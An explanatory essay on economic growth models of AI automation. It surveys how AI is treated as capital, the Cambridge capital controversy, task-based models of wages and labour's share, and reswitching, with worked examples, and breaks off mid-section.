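# Can AI be treated as ordinary capital in economic models of automation?

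## Capital, labour and the aggregate production function

Economists who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on growth and pay usually count AI systems as capital. Their models produce output from labour and capital, and capital includes the chips, data centres and software that run AI as well as lorries, machine tools and office buildings. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of this literature, Trammell and Korinek (2023) conclude that full automation of production, in which machines do every task including making more machines, would greatly raise the growth rate and lower the share of income that goes to workers. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use paths of AI capability to project GDP, wages and unemployment from 2026 to 2030. In the mildest of their three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage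 point to GDP growth by 2030.

In the 1950s and 1960s, economists in Cambridge, England, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, argued over whether "capital" can be treated as a quantity in a model. The English side showed that an economy with many kinds of machine does not always have a capital total with the properties the models need. Measured by value, the total can even rise where standard theory implies a fall. Most macroeconomists still kept using a capital total in their models.

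### Output, marginal products and shares

An aggregate production function is a formula that gives a whole economy's output from its total capital and total labour:

Y = F(K, L)

Here Y is output per year, K is capital and L is labour, usually in hours. Statistical work with such functions goes back to the 1920s, but Robert Solow of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made them the standard tool of growth theory. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), he imagined an economy with only one commodity. People consume part of it and save the rest, and K is the accumulated stock of what they save. If the commodity is corn, which a farmer can eat or plant, K has a clear unit of measurement, the bushel.

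The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with everything else fixed. Solow assumed competitive markets, in which employers hire workers until the wage equals the marginal product of labour, and rent capital until the rental price equals the marginal product of capital. If production also has constant returns to scale, so that doubling both inputs doubles output, these payments add up to the whole of output.

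Suppose an economy has 1,000 machines (K) and 1,000 workers (L), and its output follows the Cobb-Douglas form K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), which gives 1,000 units. One more machine would add about a third of a unit and one more worker about two thirds, so under competition each machine's owner receives a third of a unit for it and each worker earns two thirds. Owners of machines receive 333 units in all and workers receive 667. The capital share, the fraction of income that goes to owners of capital, is one third, and the labour share is two thirds.

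Both assumptions can fail. Solow remarked that constant returns amount to assuming there is no scarce resource, such as land, whose supply cannot be increased. Where firms have monopoly power, wages and rentals no longer match marginal products, and some income is economic rent, which is payment above what it takes to keep an input in use. Solow left the monopoly case as an open problem.

### How the shares move when capital grows

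Suppose the stock of capital grows while the number of workers stays the same. The owners of capital have more units to rent out, but each unit earns less because its marginal product falls as capital becomes more plentiful. Their share of income rises or falls depending on which effect is larger, and that depends on how easily capital can replace labour.

Economists usually measure how easily firms can substitute capital for labour by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labour that firms use when the relative price of the two changes by one per cent. If σ is below 1, capital and labour are called gross complements, and more capital lowers capital's share of income. For example, Trammell observes in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that hammers lose value when there are too few people to use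 them. If σ is above 1, the two are gross substitutes, and more capital raises capital's share. If σ is exactly 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, more capital leaves the shares unchanged.

By far the most common choice for F, according to Baqaee and Farhi (2018), in *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions*, is one in which σ is the same number everywhere. Economists call it the CES function, for constant elasticity of substitution. If one measures Y, K and L relative to their starting levels and leaves out technical change, it reads:

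Y = [a × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The number a is capital's share at the start. The rule for the shares takes a few lines to derive. The marginal product of capital in this function is a × (Y/K)^(1/σ). Multiplying by K gives the owners' total income, and dividing by Y gives their share, a × (K/Y)^((σ−1)/σ). Labour's share has the same form, with 1−a and L in place of a and K. In the ratio of the two shares Y cancels:

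capital's share ÷ labour's share = [a/(1−a)] × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

The ratio of capital's share of income to labour's is proportional to capital per worker raised to the power (σ−1)/σ. This exponent is negative when σ is below 1 and positive when σ is above 1.

Let capital's share start at one third, so that the ratio of the shares is 0.5, and let capital per worker rise tenfold. With σ = 0.6 the exponent is −2/3. Ten to that power is about 0.215, the ratio falls to about 0.108, and capital's share drops to roughly 10 per cent. With σ = 1.5 the exponent is +1/3, the ratio rises to about 1.08, and capital's share climbs to roughly 52 per cent. The same function gives output, wages and the rental on a unit of capital, here as multiples of their starting levels:

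| σ | Capital's share (from 33%) | Output per worker | Wage | Rental per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10% | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 33% | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 52% | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.41 |

The wage roughly doubles in every row. Even where labour's share of output falls from 67 to 48 per cent, workers earn almost twice as much as before because output is much larger. With constant returns and diminishing marginal products, more capital never lowers the wage as long as the production function does not change. A forecast of falling wages must therefore be based on something besides capital accumulation, such as a change in what machines can do.

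Economists often represent better machines by multiplying K by an efficiency factor, so that a chip that does twice the work counts as two chips. The share rule then applies to efficiency-adjusted capital per worker, so rapid progress in AI can change the shares even if the number of machines does not increase.

High values of σ can also allow unlimited growth without technical progress, as Solow showed in 1956. In his example of a CES function with σ = 2, capital per worker and output per worker rise without limit if people save enough. The value of σ therefore matters a great deal, and published estimates lie on both sides of 1.

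### Three meanings of capital

The arithmetic above treats K as a single number. This causes no problems in an economy whose only good is corn, but actual capital consists of many different kinds of things. The word "capital" also has at least three meanings, which a one-good model does not distinguish.

Capital can mean the physical machines, such as the number of lathes or of processors of a given model. It can also mean capital services, the productive work the machines deliver in a year, such as hours of cutting or numbers of calculations. Output depends on these services. Finally, capital can mean wealth, the price the machines would fetch on the market, which is what a household's place in the wealth distribution depends on.

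Solow's own equations link the rental of a unit of capital, which is the price of its services, to the price of the unit itself. With perfect foresight, the unit's price equals the present value of its future net rentals, which is their sum discounted at the rate of interest. The same machine, doing the same work and earning $100 at the end of each of the next five years, is worth about $471 if the interest rate is 2 per cent and about $379 if it is 10 per cent.

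Capital measured as equipment and capital measured as wealth can also change by different amounts when the interest rate is fixed. Suppose a company owns a rack of AI processors and a rival brings out a much better chip. The rack's resale price may halve, which would halve the company's capital measured as wealth, even though it still has the same number of machines and they perform as many calculations as before.

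Official statistics mostly start from money values, and correcting them for inflation does not turn them into machines. Joan Robinson, an economist at Cambridge, England, made this complaint in the 1950s, as Felipe and McCombie (2024), in *The Aggregate Production Function and Solow's "Three Denials"*, recount: a sum in constant dollars is still a sum of money. (Robinson thought labour easier, since one can count hours. Felipe and McCombie reply that an hour of one person's work is not the same input as an hour of another's, so adding up labour is a problem too.)

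### The dispute between the two Cambridges

Robinson opened the dispute in 1953 by calling the production function a "powerful instrument of miseducation", because students learned to write K before anyone told them its units. *Whatever Happened to the Cambridge Capital Theory Controversies?* (Cohen and Harcourt, 2003) sets out the argument that unlike machines can be added only by value, and that both ways of valuing them, by past costs or by future earnings, need a rate of interest. But the theory was supposed to use the quantity of capital to explain the rate of interest. With Piero Sraffa and Luigi Pasinetti, Robinson defended an older view in which profit depends on the social relations of production and on accumulation. Solow and Paul Samuelson, at MIT, defended the view that capital earns its marginal product and earns less as it becomes less scarce. In 1962 Samuelson tried to show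 that an economy with many kinds of machine could behave as if it had a single K, but his proof assumed that every industry used capital and labour in the same proportions, which in effect brought back the one-good economy. The dispute ended over reswitching, in which one technique of production is cheapest at both low and high rates of interest while another is cheapest in between. David Levhari, on the MIT side, had published a theorem that this could not happen across a whole economy. Pasinetti disproved it, and Levhari and Samuelson (1966) retracted it in *The Nonswitching Theorem is False*. In *A Summing Up*, published the same year, Samuelson admitted that the old account, in which a lower interest rate always brings more capital-intensive production, "cannot be universally valid".

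Macroeconomists still kept the single K. Baqaee and Farhi attribute this to the lack of a replacement. Sraffa wanted economists to describe in detail how commodities are used to make other commodities, but clean results were hard to obtain, and neither the data nor the computing power existed to apply the approach. Solow's function needed only labour's share and σ, or labour's share alone in the Cobb-Douglas case, and theorists of growth and of business cycles took it up again in the 1980s. Felipe and McCombie put more weight on Solow's standing in the profession, but that can only be part of the explanation, because the business-cycle theorists adopted the function too, and they founded a school of modelling that Solow rejected. Economists themselves have given practical reasons for using the function, namely that it is easy to work with and fits the data. Nunes-Pereira and Graça Moura (2024),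 who collect these reasons in *On the survival of a flawed theory of capital*, regard them as a retreat to the position that a theory need not be true so long as it is useful. Some economists on the winning side had doubts at the time. Swan (1956), in *Economic Growth and Capital Accumulation*, published a growth model much like Solow's but conceded that only "very artificial assumptions" would avoid Robinson's questions.

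### The question for forecasts about AI

Solow never claimed a rigorous basis for the aggregate function. In 1966 he called it either an "illuminating parable" or a device for handling data, which economists should drop once it stopped giving good results. This is a reasonable defence of using the function to describe the past, but a weaker one of using it to forecast an economy in which capital per worker rises tenfold and much of the new capital does the work of people, because there are no data yet from such an economy to test it against.

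Forecasts about AI differ in how much they depend on combining all capital into a single K. The 52 per cent in the example above comes from raising K/L to a power, so it can't be calculated without that K. An argument in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, seems to depend on it less. The essay reports that in every canonical model of automation, labour's share falls toward zero if automation goes far enough. It gives a reason that involves no production function. If machines can do everything that people can, and outnumber them, the owners of the machines will collect more income than everyone else earns by working. But saying that machines outnumber people still assumes some way of counting machines that may have little in common. Which conclusions about AI depend on adding unlike machines into one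 K, and which still follow when each kind of machine is modelled separately?

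## Growth models that treat AI as part of one capital stock

Most growth models of automation treat all machines as a single capital stock, K, by making one assumption, often in a single line of algebra. The simplest models have only one kind of machine. More detailed ones let machines differ in how well they do each task, and then add them together. Forecasts vary widely even within one framework. In a 2026 paper described in this section, growth is 2.5 per cent a year in 2075 under one set of input values, while income becomes infinite before 2060 under another.

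### AI as a better substitute for labour

The simplest way to add AI to a growth model is to raise σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Trammell and Korinek read the evidence as showing that σ is at or below 1 today. If so, capital alone cannot sustain growth, because each new machine adds less when there are too few workers to use it. Growth continues only if technology makes each hour of labour more productive, which it has done in rich countries at about 2 per cent a year. Trammell and Korinek call AI "transformative" once it makes capital a close enough substitute for labour that capital can drive growth on its own.

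The extreme case is perfect substitution:

Y = AK + BL

Here A is what one machine produces in a year and B is what one worker produces. Suppose people save a fraction s of output and turn it into machines, and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year. The stock of machines then grows by sY − dK a year, and dividing by K gives its growth rate:

growth rate of K = s × (A + BL/K) − d

With a fixed number of workers, BL/K shrinks towards zero as machines accumulate. Output approaches AK, and the growth rate settles at sA − d, even if technology never improves. Economists call this an AK model. If A is 0.5, people save 30 per cent of output (s) and 5 per cent of machines wear out each year (d), growth settles at 10 per cent a year. In a Cobb-Douglas economy with the same saving and no technical progress, growth would stop, because each extra machine adds less output than the last, until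 new saving only replaces the machines that wear out.

Labour's share in this economy is BL/(AK + BL). If it starts at two thirds, it falls to 17 per cent when the number of machines has risen tenfold and to 2 per cent when it has risen a hundredfold. The wage stays at B, so workers become no poorer, but they gain nothing from the growth.

Perfect substitution is not necessary for this result. Dividing the CES function from the previous section by K gives:

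Y/K = [a + (1−a) × (L/K)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is above 1, the term with L/K goes to zero as capital accumulates, and output per unit of capital approaches the constant a^(σ/(σ−1)), as in Solow's 1956 example with σ = 2. As long as σ is finite, machines still complement workers a little, and Trammell and Korinek show that wages then rise rapidly with output even while labour's share goes to zero.

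If engineers also keep improving the machines, A rises and growth accelerates. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and describe robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second. This interpretation depends on treating all capital as a single stock, K. Chips cannot produce more chips the way corn produces more corn. Making them takes lithography machines, clean rooms and power stations, which people have to build with other equipment. In the AK model, a unit of output can become any of these things at a fixed rate of exchange, so a shortage of one kind of machine never holds back the others.

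Trammell and Korinek also consider an economy in which machines build machines without human help, while consumer goods still need both capital and labour in a Cobb-Douglas mix. Consumption then grows rapidly and labour's share stays constant. They set this case aside because it requires σ to be exactly 1 in the production of consumer goods.

Capital accumulation alone never lowers wages in these models, but better robots can. Trammell and Korinek give an example with two sectors, one in which robots work alone and one in which people work with equipment in Cobb-Douglas proportions. When robots improve, owners shift capital into the robot sector until both kinds of capital earn the same return, which leaves each worker with less equipment. The wage is proportional to A^(−α/(1−α)), where A is robot productivity and α is equipment's share of income in the sector that employs people. If α is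 one third, quadrupling robot productivity halves the wage, unless productivity in the workers' own sector also rises.

This result depends on capital being able to change its form. Nobody can turn an existing lorry into a robot, so the shift would have to happen as lorries wear out and their owners buy robots instead. Wages could still fall in a model with separate kinds of machine, but the fall would take years, depending on how long the old equipment lasts.

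Research is a partial exception to the use of K, because Trammell and Korinek use computations per second to estimate how many AI researchers the world could run. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the stock of Nvidia processors in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. This capacity has been doubling about every ten months, but they doubt that automating research alone would sustain explosive growth. Under a standard estimate of how quickly new ideas become harder to find, automating research would raise long-run growth only from one third of the population growth rate to one half of it, though a burst of faster growth could come first.

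### Task models and weak links

A single σ for the whole economy cannot distinguish between the activities in which machines replace people and those in which they help them. Task models can. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied this approach to AI, building on a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira. Output requires a fixed range of tasks. Machines can do a fraction b of them, and only people can do the rest. The tasks are gross complements, so a shortage of any one limits the total. If capital is plentiful enough that nobody needs to work on a task a machine can do, each automated task gets K/b units of capital and each remaining task gets L/(1−b) units of labour. Writing ε for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output is:

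Y = [b × (K/b)^((ε−1)/ε) + (1−b) × (L/(1−b))^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

Trammell and Korinek point out that automation, represented by an increase in b, surprisingly works like an improvement in labour rather than in capital. When the number of human-only tasks halves, twice as many people can work on each one, while capital has to cover more tasks. If engineers automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, output can grow at a steady rate with no other source of progress.

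Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, take this framework to American data. In their model, the output of each task is

ψk × K + ψl × L

where K and L are the capital and labour used in that task, and ψk and ψl are their productivities there. Within a task, machines and people are perfect substitutes. Firms use whichever is cheaper, so a task passes from people to machines when ψk divided by the rental on capital overtakes ψl divided by the wage.

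Capital's productivity can differ from task to task, so the model can treat a combine harvester and a server as very different machines. But it then adds the capital in all tasks into one stock, K, and every unit earns the same rental. In the version that Jones and Tonetti use for forecasting, each unit of K is a unit of saved output, and 5 per cent of all capital wears out each year, whatever its type. In the model, a better chip raises ψk for all the capital in a task, including chips already installed. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that some progress improves only new machines, but judge the distinction unimportant for their purposes. It may matter more for AI hardware, because a faster new processor doesn't speed up older ones.

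Jones and Tonetti set ε at 0.3. Tasks are then "weak links": even infinite output of some of them leaves total output finite, because the scarcest tasks hold it back. If machines became infinitely good at tasks that now account for a fraction c of costs, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1/(1−c))^(ε/(1−ε))

Software is about 2 per cent of GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by around 1 per cent. For cognitive work, an estimated third of GDP, the gain would be less than 20 per cent. These figures are sensitive to ε. With ε = 0.5, infinitely productive cognitive work would raise GDP by 50 per cent, and with ε = 0.75, GDP would more than triple.

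They give two arguments for a low ε. First, estimates of σ usually fall below 1, and in their model σ is an upper limit on ε, because firms can respond to a change in prices by automating more tasks as well as by shifting between tasks. Second, computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of American business income that goes to information technology has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 per cent, as one would expect if computers are gross complements to everything else. But those computers did a limited set of tasks, and the share going to machines that keep taking over new tasks could rise.

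### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use the model to account for growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth not explained by increases in capital and labour. TFP growth in the American private business sector averaged 1.2 per cent a year from 1950 to 2023. To estimate the share of tasks done by machines, they asked OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far each was automated in different years. The answers imply that machines did 33 per cent of tasks in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023.

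From these numbers they infer that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. They estimate that at least 87 per cent of TFP growth would have disappeared if machines had improved just as fast but had never moved beyond the tasks they did in 1950. Machines would have earned a shrinking share of income even as they improved, and the tasks left to people would have limited output.

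At the moment a task switches from labour to capital, the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards, because the capital now doing the task improves quickly.

The 87 per cent figure is sensitive to the assumptions behind it. It drops to 57 per cent with ε = 0.1 and rises to 134 per cent with ε = 0.5. The latter implies that productivity would have fallen without further automation. If automation proceeded at half the pace the AI tool estimated, machines' advantage over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti report no figure for lost growth in that case.

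The calculation also requires a measure of the capital stock, K. When Jones and Tonetti fit an aggregate function to the data, they find that the efficiency of capital fell by 1 per cent a year, even though machines were getting better. They attribute the fall to automation, which spreads capital over more tasks. This is plausible, but they calculate the efficiency of capital as a residual, so they would find the same decline if official statistics overstated the growth of K.

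### Slow and fast acceleration

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add research that people pay for out of output. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Whether this loop produces ever faster growth depends on a number they call Φ, which is roughly

Φ ≈ [growth of ψl + (automation rate)/(1−ε)] ÷ initial growth of output

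where the automation rate is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at a constant rate. If it is above 1, growth keeps accelerating and income becomes infinite in finite time.

They run the model with two sets of numbers. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of the whole business sector, with an automation rate of 1.7 per cent and a Φ of about 0.95. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than with constant growth. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the automation rate is about 4 per cent, and Φ is about 2. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

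Labour's share of income depends on whether the last tasks are automated. If machines eventually do everything, labour's share falls to zero. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, it rises to 100 per cent, because capital becomes so abundant that only human work is scarce, and growth slows to the rate at which people improve. In an intermediate case, where the human tasks dwindle but never disappear, labour keeps a little over 60 per cent. In the historical scenario, the growth paths of the three cases are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so economists could learn almost nothing from growth statistics about which case the economy was in.

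Jones and Tonetti's forecast for the next few decades is fairly robust to the changes between their drafts, but their forecast for the distant future is not. The January 2026 draft used ε = 0.5 and found a 19 per cent gain in income by 2060, which differs little from the 13 per cent in the March version. But Φ was 1.4 in the January draft, so even a continuation of historical patterns eventually led to explosive growth. In the March version, growth settles at about 19 per cent a year in the very long run.

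In May, Jones (2026) presented a faster version of the fast scenario in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a set of slides for a talk. The scenario, labelled "Moore's Law Everywhere", shows growth rising to 13 per cent. Bayesian Investor, in the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), dates that figure to 2040 and finds it too low. The post forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, on the grounds that automation will happen sooner than Jones assumes. They disagree about how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks and how tightly those tasks will constrain growth, but neither questions the use of a single capital stock, K.

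### What happens when machines can do every task

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task humans can. They rank tasks by complexity, ideally measured by the compute a machine needs to do them. Walking over uneven ground, for example, takes far more compute than adding up a spreadsheet. In their model, machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises at a steady exponential rate.

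One unit of capital does the same work as one unit of labour in every task below the threshold. This assumption is stronger than Jones and Tonetti's, which allows machines to be better at some tasks than at others. It means K can be measured in units of the machinery that replaces one worker, but it requires that amount to be the same for an accountant as for a nurse. The threshold also rises exogenously, regardless of how much of K consists of chips.

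Suppose there are four units of capital for each worker, ε is 0.5, and a worker or a machine working alone on all tasks would produce one unit of output. The formula for task models then gives:

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Return per unit of capital | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.01 | 98% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.16 | 80% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 0.36 | 64% |
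| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 0.68 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

Automation first raises the wage and then lowers it. When 80 per cent of tasks are automated, there are too few human-only tasks to employ every worker. Some people return to tasks that machines can also do, where their wage equals the cost of using a machine instead. Korinek and Suh show that this begins when the automated fraction reaches K/(K + L), however strongly the tasks complement each other, so wages can collapse well before machines can do every task.

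More capital can postpone the collapse. For a given level of automation, Korinek and Suh work out every combination of wage and return on capital that could occur as capital per worker varies. With half of tasks automated and the numbers above, the wage can range from 1, when capital is scarce, to nearly 4, when it is almost unlimited. With 90 per cent automated the upper limit is 100, and with 99 per cent it is 10,000, because a vast stock of machines makes the last human tasks extremely valuable. Once machines can do every task, the only possible combination is a wage of 1 and a return on capital of 1. No task needs a person, so a worker is worth exactly as much as one more machine, and more saving cannot raise the wage.

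Before that point, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to capital accumulation. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, their formulas imply that wages grow fastest when machines take over 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Faster automation slows wage growth, and above 18 per cent a year, wages eventually stop growing and remain equal to a machine's earnings.

They simulate four scenarios:

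- In "business as usual", machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows at about 2 per cent a year, and wages grow almost as fast.
- In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first and collapse before the 20 years are up, and growth settles at 18 per cent a year.
- In the aggressive AGI scenario, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three.
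- In a "bout of automation", machines quickly take over many tasks but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, when enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

The 18 per cent growth rate is again the AK limit. Korinek and Suh assume that a unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year and that 10 per cent of capital wears out annually. Their formula for saving then implies that people save 56 per cent of output. This saving adds 28 per cent to the capital stock each year, and subtracting the 10 per cent that wears out leaves growth of 18 per cent. A lower A, the output per unit of capital, would reduce the growth rate directly, and A is an average over everything that a fully automated economy would need, from processors to power plants.

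Korinek and Suh are more explicit than most about this. They note that economists have traditionally "lumped together" everything except labour as capital, and suggest that this will become less useful if labour loses its importance. In one extension they separate resources in fixed supply, such as minerals, which worsens the outlook for wages. But they keep compute, robots, power plants and factories together in K. In another, compute earns unusually high returns until enough of it exists, and then becomes ordinary capital.

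### Compute as the common unit

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) drops the assumption that every worker takes the same amount of machinery to replace. In the model, AGI can do all economically valuable work using compute, but some kinds of work need more compute than others. Restrepo calls work "bottleneck" if output cannot keep growing without it, and "supplementary" otherwise. As compute expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, while people may still do some supplementary work. Output then becomes a linear function of compute and labour, as in the AK model, and grows as fast as compute does.

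A worker's wage converges to the value of the compute needed to reproduce their work. Suppose a year of a job takes 1,000 hours on a processor that rents for $20 an hour. The wage for that job will tend to $20,000 a year, since no employer would pay more for a person. Labour's share of total income depends on the fraction of the world's compute needed to do all human work. If that were 1 per cent, workers would receive about 1 per cent of income, and their share would approach zero as compute kept growing.

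Compute can be measured in operations per second, whereas K is usually measured by adding up money values. In the model, compute is still a single quantity because any unit of it can do any kind of work. Physical work also needs motors, sensors and electricity, which the price of compute would leave out unless the model counted them as part of compute.

GATE, a quantitative simulation that the research group Epoch AI released in 2025, gives compute its own stock but keeps all other capital, from warehouses to robot arms, in one K. It combines a model of AI development, in which capabilities depend on compute and algorithms, with a model of automation and a growth model. Investors choose how much to spend on computing hardware and how much on other capital, and rapid expansion raises their costs. Users can change the assumptions, so GATE produces a range of scenarios instead of one forecast.

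| Model | Capital input | What makes it one quantity | Growth | Wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitution (Trammell and Korinek) | All machines, K | Saved output becomes any machine at a fixed rate | Tends to sA − d; accelerates if A rises | Constant if labour's productivity is constant | Falls to zero |
| Jones and Tonetti | K, summed over tasks | All units earn one rental; differences between machines go into ψk | 2.5% by 2075, or explosive before 2060 | Rise while scarce tasks still need people | Zero, 100% or just over 60%, depending on the last tasks |
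| Korinek and Suh | K, including compute, robots and factories | One unit replaces one worker in any automated task | About 2%, or 18% after full automation | Keep rising, or collapse to a machine's earnings | Roughly steady, or falls to zero with AGI |
| Restrepo | Compute | Any unit can do any work | Follows the growth of compute | Tend to the value of the compute that replicates the work | Falls to zero |
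| GATE | Compute, and a separate K for the rest | Each stock is uniform within itself | Varies by scenario; can be explosive | Vary by scenario | Varies by scenario |

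## Why the value of capital depends on the rate of profit

In most of the models just described, a unit of saved output always becomes the same number of machines, so the price of a machine in terms of output never changes, and it makes no difference whether K is the number of machines or their total value. But in an economy where some industries use more machinery per worker than others, the price of a machine depends on the rate of profit, the yearly return on money invested in production. Competition tends to make this rate the same in every industry, and without risk it equals the rate of interest.

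### Adding up machines by price

Brown (1980), in *The Measurement of Capital Aggregates*, describes an economy that produces only corn and one kind of machine, which never wears out. Growing a tonne of corn takes Lc workers and Mc machines for a year, and building a machine takes Lm workers and Mm machines for a year. Under competition, the price of each good equals the wages of its workers plus the going rate of profit, r, on the value of the machines they use. If w is the wage and p the price of a machine, both in tonnes of corn, then:

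1 = w × Lc + r × p × Mc

p = w × Lm + r × p × Mm

Solving these for the price of a machine gives:

p = Lm / [Lc + r × (Mc × Lm − Mm × Lc)]

The rate of profit drops out only if the term in round brackets is zero, which happens when both industries use the same number of machines per worker. Suppose a tonne of corn takes one worker and one machine, and a new machine takes two workers and either no machines, two or four:

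| Machines needed to build a machine | Price at r = 0 | Price at r = 5% | Price at r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.67 |
| 2 (same proportions as corn) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.22 | 2.50 |

A higher rate of profit goes with a lower wage, so goods that need a lot of machinery become more expensive relative to goods that need a lot of labour. If the economy in the last row has 100 machines, a rise in the rate of profit from 5 to 10 per cent increases their value from 222 to 250 tonnes of corn, even though there are still 100 machines. In the first row, the same rise lowers the value from 182 to 167 tonnes.

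An economist must already know the rate of profit to work out whether K is 222 or 250. Robinson objected to this circularity.

The value of capital still depends on the rate of profit when machines are measured by the labour that went into them. Robinson tried this measure herself, adding interest for the time between the work and the machine's first use. Harcourt (1972), in *Search for a Will-O'-The-Wisp*, gives the example of equipment that took 40.2 units of labour to make, four periods before it came into use. The equipment counts as 48.9 units of capital at a 5 per cent rate of profit and 58.9 at 10 per cent.

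The theory also cannot measure capital in some other unit, such as weight. Petri (2025), in *The Cambridge Critique and Professor Schefold*, explains why it must use value. If capital is a single input, every unit of it must earn the same return, just as every acre of equally good land earns the same rent. A machine that earns twice as much as another, after allowing for wear, must then contain twice as much capital. Those net earnings equal the rate of interest multiplied by the machine's price, so the machine must also cost twice as much. Quantities of capital are therefore always proportional to prices.

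Swan and Samuelson, among others, replied that economists routinely solve for several unknowns at once, so it is not a problem that K and r depend on each other. Harcourt considers this unfair to Robinson, who did not object to simultaneous equations. The reply is correct, but the two price equations above have three unknowns, w, p and r, so the theory needs a third equation. Traditionally, this was a fixed supply of capital. Petri points out that a supply measured by value is not fixed, because it changes whenever r does. A model can instead start from the number of machines of each kind, but then it no longer has a single K.

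### Samuelson's surrogate production function

In his 1962 defence of the single K, Samuelson assumed that firms can choose among many techniques, or recipes for producing output, each of which uses its own kind of machine. For each technique, the price equations give a wage-profit curve, which shows the wage firms can afford to pay at every rate of profit. In the example above, the curve is a straight line, w = 1 − 2r, if building machines takes the same proportions of machines and labour as growing corn. It curves inward, towards the origin, if building machines uses less machinery per worker than growing corn does, and outward if it uses more.

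The same curve also determines the value of capital per worker, k. In a stationary economy, where output is the same every year, output per worker, y, is divided between wages and profits:

y = w + r × k, so k = (y − w) / r

When the rate of profit is zero, the wage equals output per worker, y. On a graph of the wage against the rate of profit, capital per worker, k, is therefore the steepness of a straight line from that point to the economy's current position. If a technique's wage-profit curve is a straight line, its steepness is the same everywhere, so the technique has the same amount of capital per worker at every rate of profit. Samuelson called this imaginary form of capital "jelly".

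At any given rate of profit, competition selects the technique that can pay the highest wage. Two straight lines cross at most once, so as the rate of profit rises, firms move to techniques with flatter lines, which have less capital and less output per worker. If there are very many techniques, the best available wage traces out a smooth curve whose slope is −k. A small change in r then changes the wage by dw = −k × dr, and the change in output per worker is:

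dy = dw + k × dr + r × dk = r × dk

As in Solow's model, the rate of profit equals the marginal product of jelly, the output added by one more unit of it. A 1 per cent rise in the rate of profit lowers the wage by a percentage equal to the ratio of profits to wages, so the division of income can be worked out from the slope of the curve relating the wage to the rate of profit.

All of this depends on the lines being straight, which requires Samuelson's assumption of equal proportions in every industry. Carrasco Jiménez (2026) observes in *Advanced Political Economy*, a set of lecture notes from Roma Tre University, that the surrogate function is then superfluous, because a one-good economy already has its own production function. If the lines are curved, the rule for shares gives wrong answers. In the case where it takes four machines to build one, capital's share of income at a 10 per cent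 rate of profit is 25 per cent, but inferring it from the slope of the curve gives 29 per cent.

### An example of reswitching

Unlike straight lines, curves can cross more than once. Samuelson used a simple case to show this in 1966, and Baqaee and Farhi reconstruct it as a network of inputs with dates attached. The economy has no machines. Its capital consists entirely of unfinished goods, and firms can make a unit of output in two ways:

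- Technique I uses 2 units of labour two periods before the output is ready and 6 units in the period when it is ready.
- Technique II uses 7 units of labour one period before the output is ready.

Let R = 1 + r. Wages paid one period in advance cost R times as much by the time of sale, and wages paid two periods in advance cost R² times as much. In units of the wage, technique I costs 2R² + 6 and technique II costs 7R. The costs are equal when

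2R² − 7R + 6 = 0, or (2R − 3) × (R − 2) = 0

which gives rates of profit of 50 and 100 per cent per period. If a period lasts ten years, these are about 4 and 7 per cent a year. (In Samuelson's own version, which Mises Daily's *The Reswitching Question* describes, output arrives one period later. This multiplies both costs by R and leaves the two switching points unchanged.)

At low rates of profit, technique II is cheaper because it uses less labour in total. At intermediate rates, technique I is cheaper because most of its wages are paid at the end and incur no interest. At high rates, technique II is cheaper again because of the compound interest on technique I's 2 units of early labour.

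Output per worker is 1/8, or 0.125, with technique I and 1/7, or 0.143, with technique II. If the price of output is 1, the wage is 1 divided by the cost of the cheaper technique, and the formula k = (y − w)/r gives the value of capital per worker:

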